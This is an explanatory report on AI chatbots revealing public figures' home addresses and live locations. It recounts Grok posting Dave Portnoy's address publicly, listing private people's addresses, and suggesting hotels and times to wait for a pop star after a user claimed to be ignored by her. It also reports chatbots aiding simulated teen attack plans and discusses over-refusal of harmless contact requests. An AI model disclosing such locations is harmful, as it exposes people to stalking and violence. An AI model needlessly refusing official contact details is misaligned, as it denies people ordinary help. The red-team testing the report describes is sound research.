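# AI assistants and the home addresses and live locations of public figures

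## What people ask for and where the information comes from

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok about named people, including politicians, judges, senior officials, company executives and celebrities. Some ask where a senator lives, when a judge leaves for work, or which city a singer is flying to tonight. An assistant with web search can often find the answer, because much of the material is lawfully public, but it is harder to decide whether the assistant should provide it. In December 2025 the technology site Futurism reported that Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, gave out current home addresses on request. In *Dear Chatbots*, the privacy researcher Justin Sherman (2026) took the episode as a warning to the whole industry.

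A public figure is someone who is famous or is known for an office or position. Location information means a home address, daily routine, travel plans or current whereabouts. Most of the worry is that someone will use it to turn up at the person's door or send someone else there.

Doxxing means publishing or passing on someone's private identifying details, such as a home address, without consent and in a way that exposes them to harm. Hudson, in *Is doxxing illegal?*, adds that the person who releases the details usually wants to retaliate or intimidate. Intent is an awkward test for an AI assistant, which can give an address to a malicious stranger without meaning any harm. NOTUS reported that the US Department of Homeland Security has also used the word more loosely, for filming immigration agents at work. Critics object to that use, which has little to do with where anyone lives.

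Swatting means making a false emergency report to send armed police to a target's address. In an August 2026 announcement, the FBI listed invented shootings, bombs and hostage-takings as typical stories, and calls from outside the United States as one of the warning signs. The caller can be far from the target and needs little more than an accurate address.

### One address, a list, or a whereabouts

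The simplest request is for one person's address. It may come from a constituent who wants to post a letter or from someone with a grudge, and both can word it identically.

A compilation joins scattered facts about one person into a profile, or gathers the same fact about many people into a list. A profile might give a judge's home address, her husband's workplace and her children's school. A list might give the home address of everyone on a legislative committee, though few everyday purposes require so many officials' addresses at once. Each fact might be easy to find on its own, but finding them all takes more work as the number of targets grows, and an assistant removes nearly all of that work.

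A live location is where a person is now, or will be at a known time soon. It goes out of date quickly, sometimes within minutes, but unlike an address, it includes a time. A daily routine also links a person to a place and time, and it doesn't expire, because it can be used to guess where the person will be next Tuesday at eight. A user may also move from one kind of request to another, for example by asking for an address and then asking which evenings the house is empty.

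Official places need separate treatment because courthouses, constituency offices and company headquarters exist partly so that the public can reach the people who work there. An assistant that won't give out an official's office telephone number is over-refusing, meaning that it turns down a harmless request. The White House is a home, but its location is well known and it is guarded. A private house usually has no guards or reception desk, and other people live there too. The time when a particular judge walks alone to the courthouse parking garage is still a live location, even though the courthouse's address is public.

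### Where the data lies

Governments hold much of this information. Property and tax records link owners to buildings, and court filings, business registrations and professional licenses often include an address. If a business is run from home, its registered address may be the owner's home address. Access rules vary by place. Florida treats voter registration as a public record, with exemptions, and its elections division supplies extracts on request, according to *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026), a paper that used the data to study how language models handle first names.

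Politicians' home addresses often appear on campaign websites, as Public Service Alliance's *Your address is a weapon* points out. Lawmakers sometimes post them there to show constituents that they are accessible. Candidates may also have to give an address in the papers they file to run.

Data brokers, companies that collect personal data from many sources and sell it, then combine the records. Some brokers run people-search sites, which sell or show profiles of named people with their addresses and relatives. *People Search Data Brokers, Stalking, and ‘Publicly Available Information’ Carve-Outs* (Sherman, 2023) lists sources including voting registries, property filings, marriage certificates, motor vehicle records and court documents. At the time, prices started at 95 cents a record. The FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, described one such site as selling the names of people's relatives,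 along with address histories and information about neighbors, lawsuits and home values. The relatives matter for a public figure because a family shares a house, and removing one member's entry leaves the others in place.

Information about travel comes from different sources. Aircraft broadcast signals that hobbyists can receive and post online. Rallies, concerts, hearings and investor conferences have published schedules, and public figures want people to know when and where these events are, though perhaps not where they go before or after. Photographs and posts can reveal a location unintentionally, for example through a street sign or shopfront in the background. In its announcement, the FBI warns that criminals can use innocuous-looking images.

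### How an assistant reaches it

An assistant can produce location information from memory, from a web search, or by acting as an agent that searches repeatedly and combines the results.

Memory here means the text developers trained the model on. That text contains personal details nobody chose to include. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) found that one large dataset scraped from the web contains résumés that disclose addresses. Brokers also supply some data directly. In California, 31 of 578 registered brokers reported sharing consumer data with a generative-AI developer, or selling it to one, within the past year, according to A1.ro's *ChatGPT poate să îți dezvăluie adresa și numărul de telefon*, a Romanian news report.

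Models can repeat some personal information from their training data exactly. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026) tested this with 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from training documents, giving models the words that came just before each one. An open model with 6.9 billion parameters completed 13.6% of them exactly, and one with 160 million completed 2.7%. The test did not cover street addresses, and an ordinary user would not have the preceding words to type in. Recall is weaker still for people whom the training text rarely mentions, and *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) notes that models may then invent wrong attributes. Wrong answers can still affect real people. *Klepetalniki razkrivajo zasebne telefonske številke* (Guo), the Slovene edition of an MIT Technology Review article, describes an Israeli engineer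 who heard from a stranger because Gemini had presented his private number as a payment company's help line. A made-up address for a hated politician could likewise belong to somebody.

An assistant that can search mostly doesn't need to rely on memory. It sends a query, reads a few results and reports what they contain, so it can repeat details from a people-search profile or a campaign page almost unchanged.

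An agent runs that step in a loop. It reads a page, notes what it has learned, works out what is still missing and writes the next query. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference on 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part. Each search started from a name and an employer, and human reviewers then checked the facts. The figures below are averages per person, and all the machine results come from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

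| Method | Facts found | Facts accurate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 3.7 | 0% | 4 seconds |
| Model with search | 7.6 | 71% | 13 seconds |
| Model with search and extended reasoning | 9.2 | 92% | 4.6 minutes |
| Repeated-search agent | 70.3 | 92% | 5.3 minutes |
| Human experts | 15.4 | 100% | 18 minutes |

Most of the gain in accuracy comes from search, while the agent mainly collects more facts. The cost stayed under $3 a person. These numbers don't measure how often an agent finds a home address, because the facts covered whole profiles and academics have unusually complete and orderly public records. Politicians and celebrities also have extensive public records, but theirs are mixed with rumors and information about other people with the same name. GPT-4o is now an old model, so the table probably understates what a current agent can collect.

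Chen and colleagues also describe what they and others call the mosaic effect, in which pieces of information from separate sources, each harmless on its own, together reveal something that appears in none of them. For example, a running club's results, a school newsletter and a tagged photograph from a café might together reveal somebody's weekday morning routine. Nobody could ask a site to take the routine down, because no site published it.

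### Why people ask

Most people who want to write to a representative need an office address, and a good answer gives them one without discussing homes. Protest organizers can also usually work with an office or a public event. Some prefer the official's house because a crowd there is harder to ignore, which also makes their request hard to distinguish from an attempt at intimidation.

Other purposes do involve a home address. A person who sues an official may have to get legal papers to them, sometimes at their residence, although professional process servers, who are bound by rules, can find the address instead. A voter may suspect that a council member lives outside the district, and an assistant could help establish whether that is true without giving the street number. Reporters and watchdogs have a stronger claim to the records themselves. Sherman gives the example of checking an elected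 official's property holdings after an allegation of corruption, where the deed may be the evidence.

Security teams also ask for this information. The FBI advises people to review what is online about them that could help a swatter, and the Public Service Alliance offers officials discounted services that remove their data from broker sites. Removing a listing requires finding it first, so a bodyguard may have a legitimate reason to ask an assistant to "find everything that shows where my client lives." That request calls for a full compilation, and a stalker could make it in the same words.

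In 1999 a man who was stalking Amy Boyer, aged 20, bought details about her from a broker called Docusearch, including where she worked, then went there and killed her. The New Hampshire Supreme Court held in *Remsburg v. Docusearch* (2003), as Sherman recounts, that stalking is foreseeable enough for an investigator to owe reasonable care to the person whose details it discloses, especially when it knows neither the client nor the client's purpose. An AI assistant is nearly always in that position. The ruling concerned an investigator selling to a client and does not settle what a developer owes to the person a free chatbot answer is about, but the reasoning applies fairly naturally there too.

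### Practical obscurity and contextual integrity

In *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a version of the argument that people have no privacy interest in information that is already public. A CBS correspondent and the Reporters Committee had asked the FBI for the rap sheet of Charles Medico, whose family's company a state commission had linked to organized crime. They wanted only the parts that were already matters of public record. The appeals court thought his privacy interest in such material was minimal at best, but the Supreme Court saw a "vast difference" between records that could be found by diligently searching courthouses and police stations and a computerized summary that collected them in one place. It used the government's phrase "practical obscurity" for the protection a formally public fact has because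 it is hard to find.

Five years later, in *Department of Defense v. FLRA* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to home addresses. Unions wanted the addresses of federal employees they represented, including people who had chosen not to give them. The Court accepted that phone books and voter lists often contain addresses, but held that the privacy interest "does not dissolve simply because that information may be available to the public". It also noted that the unions could approach the employees at work, and that advertisers would have the same right to the list under the Freedom of Information Act. A chatbot that cannot check who is typing has much the same problem, because it would give the constituent's answer to anyone who worded the question the same way.

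Both rulings limit what the government must release, but neither stops a private website from publishing an address. Over decades, people-search sites have made addresses much easier to find, and a profile can cost less than a dollar. A useful way to judge a chatbot's answer is by its added risk, meaning how much it raises the chance of harm compared with what the asker could have found without it. The increase may be small for one widely listed address. It is larger for a list of fifty homes, or for a judge who has used an address-protection law to get the listings taken down.

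The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) gives an account of privacy that does not depend on effort. On this view, privacy is preserved when information flows according to the norms of its setting. Each flow has five parts: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the terms on which it is passed on. Changing any one of them can turn an acceptable flow into a violation. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, gives the example of a doctor who may discuss a patient's symptoms with a colleague to reach a diagnosis but leaves out the patient's name.

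A judge's neighbors know the judge's home address because they live there too. The judge knows them, and they use the address to return a misdelivered parcel. The county records it in a deed so that buyers, lenders and tax collectors can tell who owns the land. When deeds were kept only on paper, a stranger had to know which county to try, travel there during business hours and perhaps deal with a clerk. A chatbot gives the address in seconds to anyone who has the judge's name, possibly one message after the user has complained about losing a case. The address is the same in each case, but the recipient, the terms of access and the chance that someone dangerous reads it are different.

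The main difficulty with the theory is that norms change. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (2026) recalls that American cities once delivered every home a book listing nearly everyone's address, and people thought this was normal. People also disagree about current norms. In a survey of 60 people by Chen and colleagues, respondents rated an assembled profile as more invasive than the separate facts, but they disagreed widely on whether looking into public information invades privacy at all.

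The two ideas can also lead to different conclusions. A candidate who posts a home address on a campaign website has given up its obscurity. But the candidate posted it for constituents who might want to talk, and an assistant that copies it into a spreadsheet of legislators' homes sends it to a different audience on terms the candidate never agreed to.

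## Grok's disclosures of home addresses in 2025 and later tests of chatbots

On the last weekend of November 2025, Dave Portnoy, founder of the American sports media company Barstool Sports, posted a picture on X of his front lawn, which somebody had vandalized to mock him over his feud with a college football coach. The picture showed landscaping and a novelty mailbox but no address. Another user said they loved the mailbox, tagged Grok and asked where this was. On November 29, Grok replied that it was Portnoy's home and gave the full address. Wilkins reported for Futurism in *Grok Appears to Have Doxxed Dave Portnoy’s Home Address* that the reply had more than 1.3 million views and was still up.

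Portnoy didn't answer Futurism's request for comment and never confirmed the address. Wilkins checked street-level imagery of the address, which seemed to show the yard in the photograph, and a newspaper report on Portnoy's purchase of the house had named the same town. It is unclear how Grok found the address. It may have matched something in the photograph, but searching for Portnoy's name would have been easier, since the post included it and sales of expensive houses generate deeds and press coverage.

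The user who asked seems to have been curious rather than hostile. But Grok answers in public on X, so its reply published the address to everyone reading the thread, which is doxxing in the ordinary sense, whatever anyone intended. In most of the tests described below, a chatbot answers one person in a private chat. The vandals already knew where the house was, but the reply gave the address to a very large audience that presumably included people who dislike Portnoy. Wilkins thought Portnoy's history of controversy was a reason for extra care.

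### Futurism's test of 33 private people

Futurism then gave the free web version of Grok the names of 33 people who were not public figures, as Harrison Dupré describes in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*. The prompts could be as short as a name followed by the word "address".

| What Grok returned | Names |
|---|---|
| Correct, current home address | 10 |
| Address that was once correct but is out of date | 7 |
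| Correct work address | 4 |
| Details of other people instead | About 12 |
| Refusal | 1 |

These counts add up to 34, so either one name belongs in two rows or the article's "dozen" is approximate. Either way, Grok gave a correct current home address for about three names in ten.

Grok's answers also often included information the reporters hadn't requested, such as phone numbers, email addresses, and lists of relatives and where they lived. One prompt with just a first and last name and "address" produced the person's current and previous homes, workplace, email and phone number. Another answer named several of the person's children. Grok often listed people with similar names, gave an address for each, and asked for more information to refine the search. Twice it showed two such lists and asked the user to choose between them, which is a common way for developers to collect feedback on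 their models.

Grok probably found the home addresses by searching the web rather than reproducing them from its training data. Sherman points out that Futurism's screenshots attribute at least some of them to a data broker. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all declined similarly simple prompts, citing privacy, so developers can evidently build assistants that withhold home addresses. xAI did not respond to Futurism. Its terms of service already prohibited using Grok to violate a person's privacy.

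With only 33 names, the true rate of correct addresses could be anywhere from roughly 17% to 47%, even if the names had been drawn at random from the population. They probably weren't, because the reporters needed people whose addresses they could check. Harrison Dupré doesn't say how many prompts went to the other three chatbots, so their refusal rates can't be calculated. Tests on private people are also a poor guide to how chatbots handle senators and film stars. A famous name brings up far more material, but it might also trigger a safeguard that an unknown name doesn't.

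The OECD, an intergovernmental organization, keeps a public record of AI failures. Its entry on Grok's disclosures, *Grok AI Chatbot Exposes Sensitive Personal Data of Individuals*, classes them as an incident, meaning harm has already happened, rather than a hazard, meaning harm could happen. An AI system wrote the entry, which describes the harm as a loss of privacy and doesn't identify anyone who received a threat or an unwelcome visitor as a result.

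### Approaching a pop star and an athlete

Futurism also asked Grok how to get near famous people. *Elon Musk’s Grok Is Providing Extremely Detailed and Creepy Instructions for Stalking*, by Harrison Dupré, describes a conversation about a world-famous pop star on tour. Grok first offered general tips about her concerts. When the reporters claimed that the star was their girlfriend and had been ignoring them, Grok treated this as true and reassured them. They then asked how to surprise her in person. Grok sent map links to hotels where, according to its reply, she appeared to be staying, and suggested a place and time to wait. It attributed this information to recent posts by fans.

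That is a live location, and Grok gave it to a user who had just described an imaginary relationship with the singer. The article doesn't say whether she was at any of the hotels. If she wasn't, the reply would have sent an obsessed fan to the wrong hotel, but the same method might work on another day.

The reporters also asked Grok how to meet a professional athlete at his house. Grok said it couldn't help with a meeting at his private home, but then gave information about the house and where he lives, and suggested other places where they might run into him during an ordinary week. A researcher who checked only for refusal wording would have scored this reply as safe, even though it contained most of a daily routine.

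Other leading chatbots immediately resisted the same prompts. The test is anecdotal, since it covered only two celebrities and the reporters were looking for bad answers. Harrison Dupré also mentions a case in which the US Department of Justice alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged a violent stalker, so a chatbot that behaves well in a reporter's test may not do so in a long conversation with a real stalker. xAI again did not immediately reply.

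### Tests of other chatbots in 2026

In January 2026, Sherman, who writes for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, asked the chatbots Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI whether they could provide "someone's home address". All four refused. The question didn't name anyone, so the chatbots had no address to give, and their refusals are weak evidence of how they would treat a real name.

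Sherman learned more by asking where else he might find an address. Gemini named several people-search sites. ChatGPT described the kinds of places where addresses appear, noted that some people, such as judges, have legal protection, and listed ten brokers only when he asked for them. Sherman prefers ChatGPT's answer because it leaves the user with one more step. He acknowledges that a search engine would also lead a violent person to the brokers. He asked only two chatbots this second question. He left it to others to test models from outside the United States, such as those of Mistral and DeepSeek, or to try to talk the chatbots out of refusing.

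In May 2026 Eileen Guo of MIT Technology Review reported that chatbots were giving out people's real phone numbers. Some of her material came from researchers studying how chatbots can be used to find personal information. The University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab's *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People's Real Phone Numbers* (2026) names them as doctoral student Yael Eiger and her collaborators Meira Gilbert and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva, and describes the research as ongoing. Individual cases from unfinished work can show that a disclosure is possible but not how common it is.

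Guo's article prompted Matt Novak, a journalist at Gizmodo, to test five chatbots on himself. ChatGPT, which had refused Futurism's requests in December, gave him his real but outdated home address and phone number, apparently from a decade-old document he had sent to a government agency. When he asked for another number in California, it gave him one belonging to a different Matt Novak.

Grok refused to give Novak his own phone number, even when he pleaded that it was a matter of life and death. It was also the only chatbot to recognize that he was asking about himself. Claude still refused after he said that Novak had once given him the number and he had forgotten it. Perplexity, an AI search service, withheld the number but gave his username on the messaging app Signal. Gemini also withheld the number and directed him to his published email addresses. But when he entered his phone number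 and asked whose it was, Gemini correctly named him, which the other four chatbots would not do.

Novak reports asking Grok for a phone number, not an address, so his test can't show that xAI had fixed the problem Futurism found. He also tested only his own details, and he has moved from the United States to Australia, which may be why ChatGPT found only old American ones. Still, two tests about five months apart got opposite results from ChatGPT. The wording, the person, the model version and chance could each explain the difference, and none of these reports repeated a prompt often enough to show which did.

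In November 2026, SpaceXAI, which now operates Grok, said it had strengthened the chatbot's safety measures since US government auditors tested it that spring, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). The auditors tested whether Grok would help plan attacks on crowds and the power grid, so the statement doesn't show how Grok responds when given a name and the word "address".

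### Politicians' offices in a test about violence

Politicians did appear as targets in a larger test by CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in November and December 2025 and tested ten chatbots on 18 scenarios, including school shootings, political assassinations and synagogue bombings. Grok was not tested. On average, the chatbots gave usable help in about 75% of responses and discouraged violence in 12%. Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI 97% of the time, while Claude discouraged violence in 76% of its responses.

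Some of this help involved locations. Newser's *Chatbots Thought They Were Teens, Encouraged Violence* (2026) mentions office addresses for politicians, and Better Internet for Kids (2026), a European Union site on children's online safety, mentions maps and layouts of political offices. Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, gave the address of a party's headquarters and asked whether the user was "planning a little raid".

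An assistant should normally give out a politician's office address, but in these conversations the user's earlier messages about violence made doing so dangerous. Newser, summarizing CNN's findings, reports that only Claude consistently connected the user's earlier messages to their later requests. A developer that allowed office addresses and blocked home addresses would have let all of these addresses through.

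These accounts don't mention any home addresses, so they provide little evidence of how chatbots handle requests for them, which are riskier. Gizmodo also found the study limited in scope and statistical rigor. The 18 scenarios were meant to provoke failures, so the percentages don't measure how often chatbots fail in ordinary use. Meta told CNN that it had taken steps to fix the problem, and Google and OpenAI said they had introduced new models since the test.

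All of these testers used a chat window, but assistants increasingly act through tools such as email. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which models received requests to send someone private information about a third person, as well as harmless requests to send a professional update. The models refused the private requests less often when acting through a tool, although the size of the drop varied by model. A chatbot that refuses to give a judge's address in a chat might therefore still put it in a message to someone else.

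### Wrong and outdated addresses

Grok gave Futurism the correct home address for ten names, an old address for seven, and someone else's address for about a dozen.

If a user goes to a politician's outdated address to confront them, the new residents may never have met the politician. They have no security staff, and the police have no reason to warn them about threats against someone else. They can say that the politician has moved, but an angry visitor may not believe them. A swatter who relies on the old listing sends the police to their home. They may also have trouble getting the listing taken down, because it carries another person's name.

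Namesakes face a similar problem, because a user who receives a list of people with similar names and their addresses can try each one in turn. People do act on wrong answers, as the Israeli engineer in Guo's article learned. Wilkins raises the possibility that Grok's address for Portnoy was also wrong, in which case Grok gave over a million people a stranger's address as his.

ChatGPT warned Novak that it couldn't verify whether the phone number it gave him was current. Such a warning is useful to an honest user, but it doesn't help the people who now live at someone else's old address, and a user with a grudge may go there to check.

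More accurate answers would protect these bystanders, but they would also lead more users to the target's home. To protect both, a developer has to give out fewer home addresses. Laws that let officials remove their listings could also put bystanders at risk. If a judge gets a current address taken down but an older one stays online, a chatbot that searches for the judge may find only the old house, which somebody else has since bought.

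### Measuring over-refusal

A developer could prevent nearly all of these disclosures by making its assistant refuse any question about where a named person can be found. That would also block questions about when a senator's office opens or where a company has its headquarters. Researchers measure such needless refusals with harmless questions that resemble harmful ones.

XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues released in 2023, was an early test of this sort. It pairs safe questions with similar-looking unsafe ones. Most have nothing to do with privacy, but one group covers public figures, with harmless questions about public facts and harmful ones about private details. A model that reacts only to the famous name will refuse both.

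*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) measured over-refusal with 214 safe questions from XSTest and 962 from OR-Bench, a larger collection. A separate AI model classified each reply as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal. The over-refusal rate is the share of replies that were refusals of either kind.

Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, gave six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google 7,664 questions from ten public collections and found the classic over-refusal tests close to saturated. The models now refuse so few of the harmless questions in these tests that the scores barely distinguish one model from another. This suggests that current models rarely refuse a question merely because it contains an alarming word. The results are weaker evidence about requests for an official's contact details, which make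 up a small part of these collections.

Newer tests aim to use questions that sound more like those of real users. *SSP-Bench* (2026) used a model to write harmless questions on sensitive subjects in casual language, most of them 8 to 15 words long. The model was told to leave out justifications such as "for my thesis", because real users tend to assume good faith and just ask. Somebody who wants to write to a senator is also likely to ask for an address without explaining why. If every harmless question in a test came with a reason, an assistant that treats unexplained questions as suspicious would score better than it should.

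Systems that are better at refusing harmful requests have also tended to refuse more harmless ones. *Blind Refusal* (2026) cites 2025 research that found a correlation of 0.89 between models' safety scores and their over-refusal rates across 32 systems, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. Jordan's results suggest that this trade-off is much weaker in newer models, at least on the older questions.

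*Blind Refusal* also criticizes these tests for counting a refusal as a mistake only when the request is safe. The paper is about people who want to get around unjust rules, but the criticism applies just as well to home addresses. Even a process server's or a reporter's request for an address isn't safe in the tests' sense, because the answer would be equally useful to a stalker. Refusing such a request therefore doesn't change an assistant's over-refusal score.

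In Novak's test, he asked for his own number, which is harmless, but Claude couldn't verify that it was his and refused. Gemini also withheld the number, but it pointed him to email addresses he had chosen to publish. In Sherman's test, Gemini and ChatGPT refused to give a home address but offered to look for an office or business address. A constituent who wants to complain about a vote loses almost nothing from such an answer, whereas a plain refusal might leave them with no way to get in touch. Scoring chatbots only on whether they refused could easily miss that difference.

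### The argument that addresses are already public

The best-known defense of chatbots that give out home addresses is that the addresses are already public. Harrison Dupré describes this defense in the article on the 33 names, writing that Grok was arguably just sifting through existing databases, which generally don't break federal privacy law. The telephone book is the usual precedent, but search engines are a closer one, since a user who gets a refusal can search for the same name and find a people-search site. On this view, refusals mainly inconvenience honest people, and the brokers who sell the addresses are to blame for any resulting harm. Sherman agrees that brokers are responsible for what they sell, but still wants chatbot companies to stop adding to the problem.

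The telephone book is an imperfect precedent for Grok's disclosures. It covered one area, so a reader had to know roughly where a person lived, and people could ask to be left out. Grok also supplied previous addresses, employers and children's names, which users hadn't asked for and telephone books didn't list.

The comparison with search engines is harder to answer. Harrison Dupré replies that broker sites are crowded and confusing, while Grok was strikingly efficient at checking them against social media profiles, workplace websites and school records. Someone using a search engine has to work out which of several people with the same name is the right one. Grok did that for them, but about a dozen of its answers were about other people, which suggests that it did so unevenly.

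How much this convenience matters depends on who is asking. Someone who spends months planning an attack will probably find the address with or without a chatbot, but someone furious about having just lost a court case might give up after three confusing websites and a payment page. The tests described here don't measure how much a chatbot helps. Researchers could measure this by asking two groups to find the same addresses, one with a chatbot and one with only a search engine, and comparing their speed and accuracy. According to IBTimes UK, the government auditors who tested Grok in 2026 agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of their investigation.

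*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) argues that attacks on privacy have become so much easier than defenses that people may have to rethink what counts as private online. Home addresses show the same imbalance. A legislator who wants their address off people-search sites has to deal with each site separately and check later that the listing hasn't come back, while a user can ask a chatbot for the addresses of a whole committee in one message.

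The strongest evidence against the "already public" argument comes from *When Privacy Becomes a Weapon* (2026), which draws on the accounts of people who survived doxxing in mainland China. Their university's website might have listed their awards, or a magazine might have printed a contributor's name and home address, but these sources were rarely enough on their own. The harm came when doxxers combined such details, tied them to a verified name or address, and passed the profile to a hostile audience. Survivors also often suspected that their phone numbers and home addresses had come from illicit data sellers rather than from any page they could find, so some of what looks public in a finished profile may never have been public.

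Chen and colleagues found similar complaints in a Chinese social media discussion of AI search tools. It began with a post about universities' promotional articles, which name students who take part in academic and other activities. The person who posted it was frightened that an AI tool could find a particular student from a name and a rough region. Thousands of people commented, and some described harassment and anxiety. They mostly blamed the school for publishing the information and the platform for making it so easy to find. One viral post can't show what the public thinks, but these commenters evidently didn't think the school's decision to publish excused the platform.

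Public figures have a weaker claim to be left alone than students do, and they put much more of their lives online themselves. The argument is fairly persuasive for a single address that a candidate has posted on a campaign page, but much less persuasive for the pop star's hotel. In that case, Grok used fans' public posts about sightings of her to suggest where to wait for her the next morning.

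## The 2025 shootings of Minnesota lawmakers at their homes

Around 2 a.m. on June 14, 2025, Vance Boelter, 57, wearing tactical armor and a silicone mask, knocked on the door of Minnesota state senator John Hoffman and shouted that he was the police. He shot Hoffman and his wife Yvette, who both survived. That night he also killed Melissa Hortman, a former speaker of the state House of Representatives, and her husband Mark at their home. Investigators later found notebooks in which he had written officials' addresses and the names of people-search sites. These notebooks provide better evidence than usual of how an attacker found his targets.

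### Four homes in one night

The Justice Department's *After Two-Day Manhunt, Suspect Charged with Shooting Two Minnesota Lawmakers* (2025) summarizes the federal complaint, and Sottile's *Extensive planning and a list of names* goes through the 20-page FBI affidavit for CNN. At the Hoffmans' door, Boelter shone a flashlight in the couple's faces and claimed that someone had reported a shooting inside. They realized that he was wearing a mask, and John Hoffman tried to push him out. Boelter then shot the couple repeatedly. He also fired at their daughter Hope, who was unhurt and called 911. At the sentencing, John Hoffman said that he had nine bullet holes in his body and his wife had eight in hers, according to KIRO 7's *Man who killed Minnesota lawmaker, spouse, gets 2 life terms* (2026).

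Boelter then drove to the home of Kristin Bahner, a state representative, who was away. Next he parked down the street from the home of Ann Rest, a state senator. By this time police knew the Hoffmans had been shot and had sent an officer to check on Rest. At 2:36 a.m. the officer came across Boelter in an SUV that looked like a squad car, took him for a colleague and tried to speak to him. Boelter stared straight ahead. The officer went on to the house, and by the time other officers arrived the SUV had gone.

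The official accounts of that visit differ. The Justice Department's *Vance Boelter Indicted for the Murders of Melissa and Mark Hortman* (July 2025) said nobody was home at either address. When Boelter pleaded guilty a year later, he admitted that the officer had intercepted him outside Rest's home, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Vance Boelter pleads guilty, will serve life in prison for his attacks*.

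He went from there to the Hortmans' house. Officers sent to check on the couple arrived while he was standing at the front door. He shot Mark Hortman, ran inside and killed Melissa Hortman as she tried to escape up the stairs. He fled on foot, and police caught him about 43 hours later in a field a mile from his family's home.

### The notebooks

Officers found notebooks in the SUV and at Boelter's home. The notebooks listed more than 45 Minnesota state and federal officials, mostly or all Democrats, often with home addresses. Hortman was on several lists, with her address and details of her house and family. A year later, *Man who killed Minnesota lawmaker and her husband pleads guilty to murder* (Romine, Rose and Kuznia, 2026) gave a figure of nearly 70 names without explaining the difference. The earlier figure may have left out people from other states, since a member of Congress from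 Michigan also reported being on the lists.

In one notebook, Boelter listed eleven people-search sites and noted which were free and how much a user needed to know about someone before searching, according to The Record's *Minnesota lawmaker's alleged killer had list of data broker websites in car* (2025). He also wrote that most American property records are public. The notes compare the sites but don't show which one he used to find each address. He could have taken some from property records or campaign websites.

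Experts told The Record that the evidence in this case was the strongest yet recovered tying a data broker to the murder of a public official. One of them, Jeff Jockisch, has a commercial interest in the danger because he is a partner in a company that sells digital protection to executives. He complained that police rarely check whether attackers used data brokers, so earlier cases may have gone unnoticed.

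Besides using websites, Boelter carried out surveillance and took notes on the homes and people he targeted, according to Joe Thompson, the acting US attorney (Fortune, 2025). Thompson said part of this surveillance was meant to find home addresses and relatives, so the online searches evidently had not given Boelter all the information he wanted. In court, Boelter agreed that he had planned the attack for months.

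### The federal and state cases

A federal grand jury indicted Boelter on six counts in July 2025: two of stalking, two of murder with a firearm and two of shooting. The stalking counts in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Criminal Complaint* (2025) cover surveillance of a person with intent to kill, injure, harass or intimidate, and required the use of interstate facilities. The Justice Department's *Boelter Pleaded Guilty for His Role in the Stalking and Murder* lists GPS navigation and the internet among the systems he used to plan and carry out the attacks. Searching for a legislator's address is ordinarily legal, but Boelter's intent made his preparations criminal.

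He pleaded guilty to all six counts on June 11, 2026, after prosecutors agreed not to seek the death penalty, and on July 23 a judge sentenced him to two life terms plus 40 years. His motive is still unclear. He did not explain why he chose the Hortmans or the Hoffmans in his written confession to the director of the FBI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Man pleads guilty to assassinating a top Minnesota Democrat and her husband* (2026).

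Minnesota is prosecuting Boelter separately, on charges that include two counts of first-degree murder and four of attempted murder. CBS News' *Judge denies Vance Boelter's change of venue request for state trial* reports that a judge refused in November 2026 to move that trial out of Hennepin County. It should begin on May 10, 2027. State prosecutors have tried to keep sensitive personal information in the evidence from Boelter because they discovered blog posts he had written in jail, according to CBS News' *State trial for convicted Minnesota lawmaker killer delayed until 2027*. Although he is in custody, other people could read any such information he published.

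### What officials took down

Some states quickly removed addresses they had published. North Dakota's legislature took members' home addresses off its website, and Colorado temporarily closed its online campaign finance database, which contained lawmakers' addresses. These steps take little effort, but they don't remove the copies that data brokers have already made, and voters lose an easy way to check that a member lives in the district.

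At the time of the attack, the federal government and most states gave elected officials no right to make data brokers delete their home addresses. A Vermont bill to create that right had passed the state House but stalled in the Senate. Its drafter, Representative Monique Priestley, told The Record that another lawmaker texted her for the wording two days after the shootings. Senator Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota, whose name was reportedly in Boelter's notebooks, had proposed a federal version with Senator Ted Cruz in 2023, but it did not pass.

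Another response is police protection away from the legislature, which doesn't depend on keeping an address secret. During 2025 the US Capitol Police, who protect Congress, increased their formal agreements with local forces from about 115 to more than 350. These agreements allow them to pay local officers to help guard members of Congress in their home districts, but don't cover state legislators like Hortman.

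### How many threats officials receive

The figures for Congress below come from the U.S. Capitol Police's *USCP Threat Assessment Cases for 2025* (2026). Those for judges come from Mother Jones' *Politicians' reckless rhetoric is putting federal judges in danger* (2026), including the long-run averages, which Reuters calculated. The Secret Service figure comes from STL.News' *Secret Service Faces Rising Threats and Policy Gaps* (2026), which repeats what the agency's director told CBS.

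| Targets | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Congress | 14,938 cases in 2025, up from 9,474 in 2024 | Concerning statements, behavior and communications directed at members, families, staff and the Capitol complex |
| Federal judges | Up 57% in fiscal 2025 | "Security incidents of significant concern" |
| Supreme Court justices | Up 25% in 2025, with a 38% rise expected in 2026 | Threats, according to the court's police |
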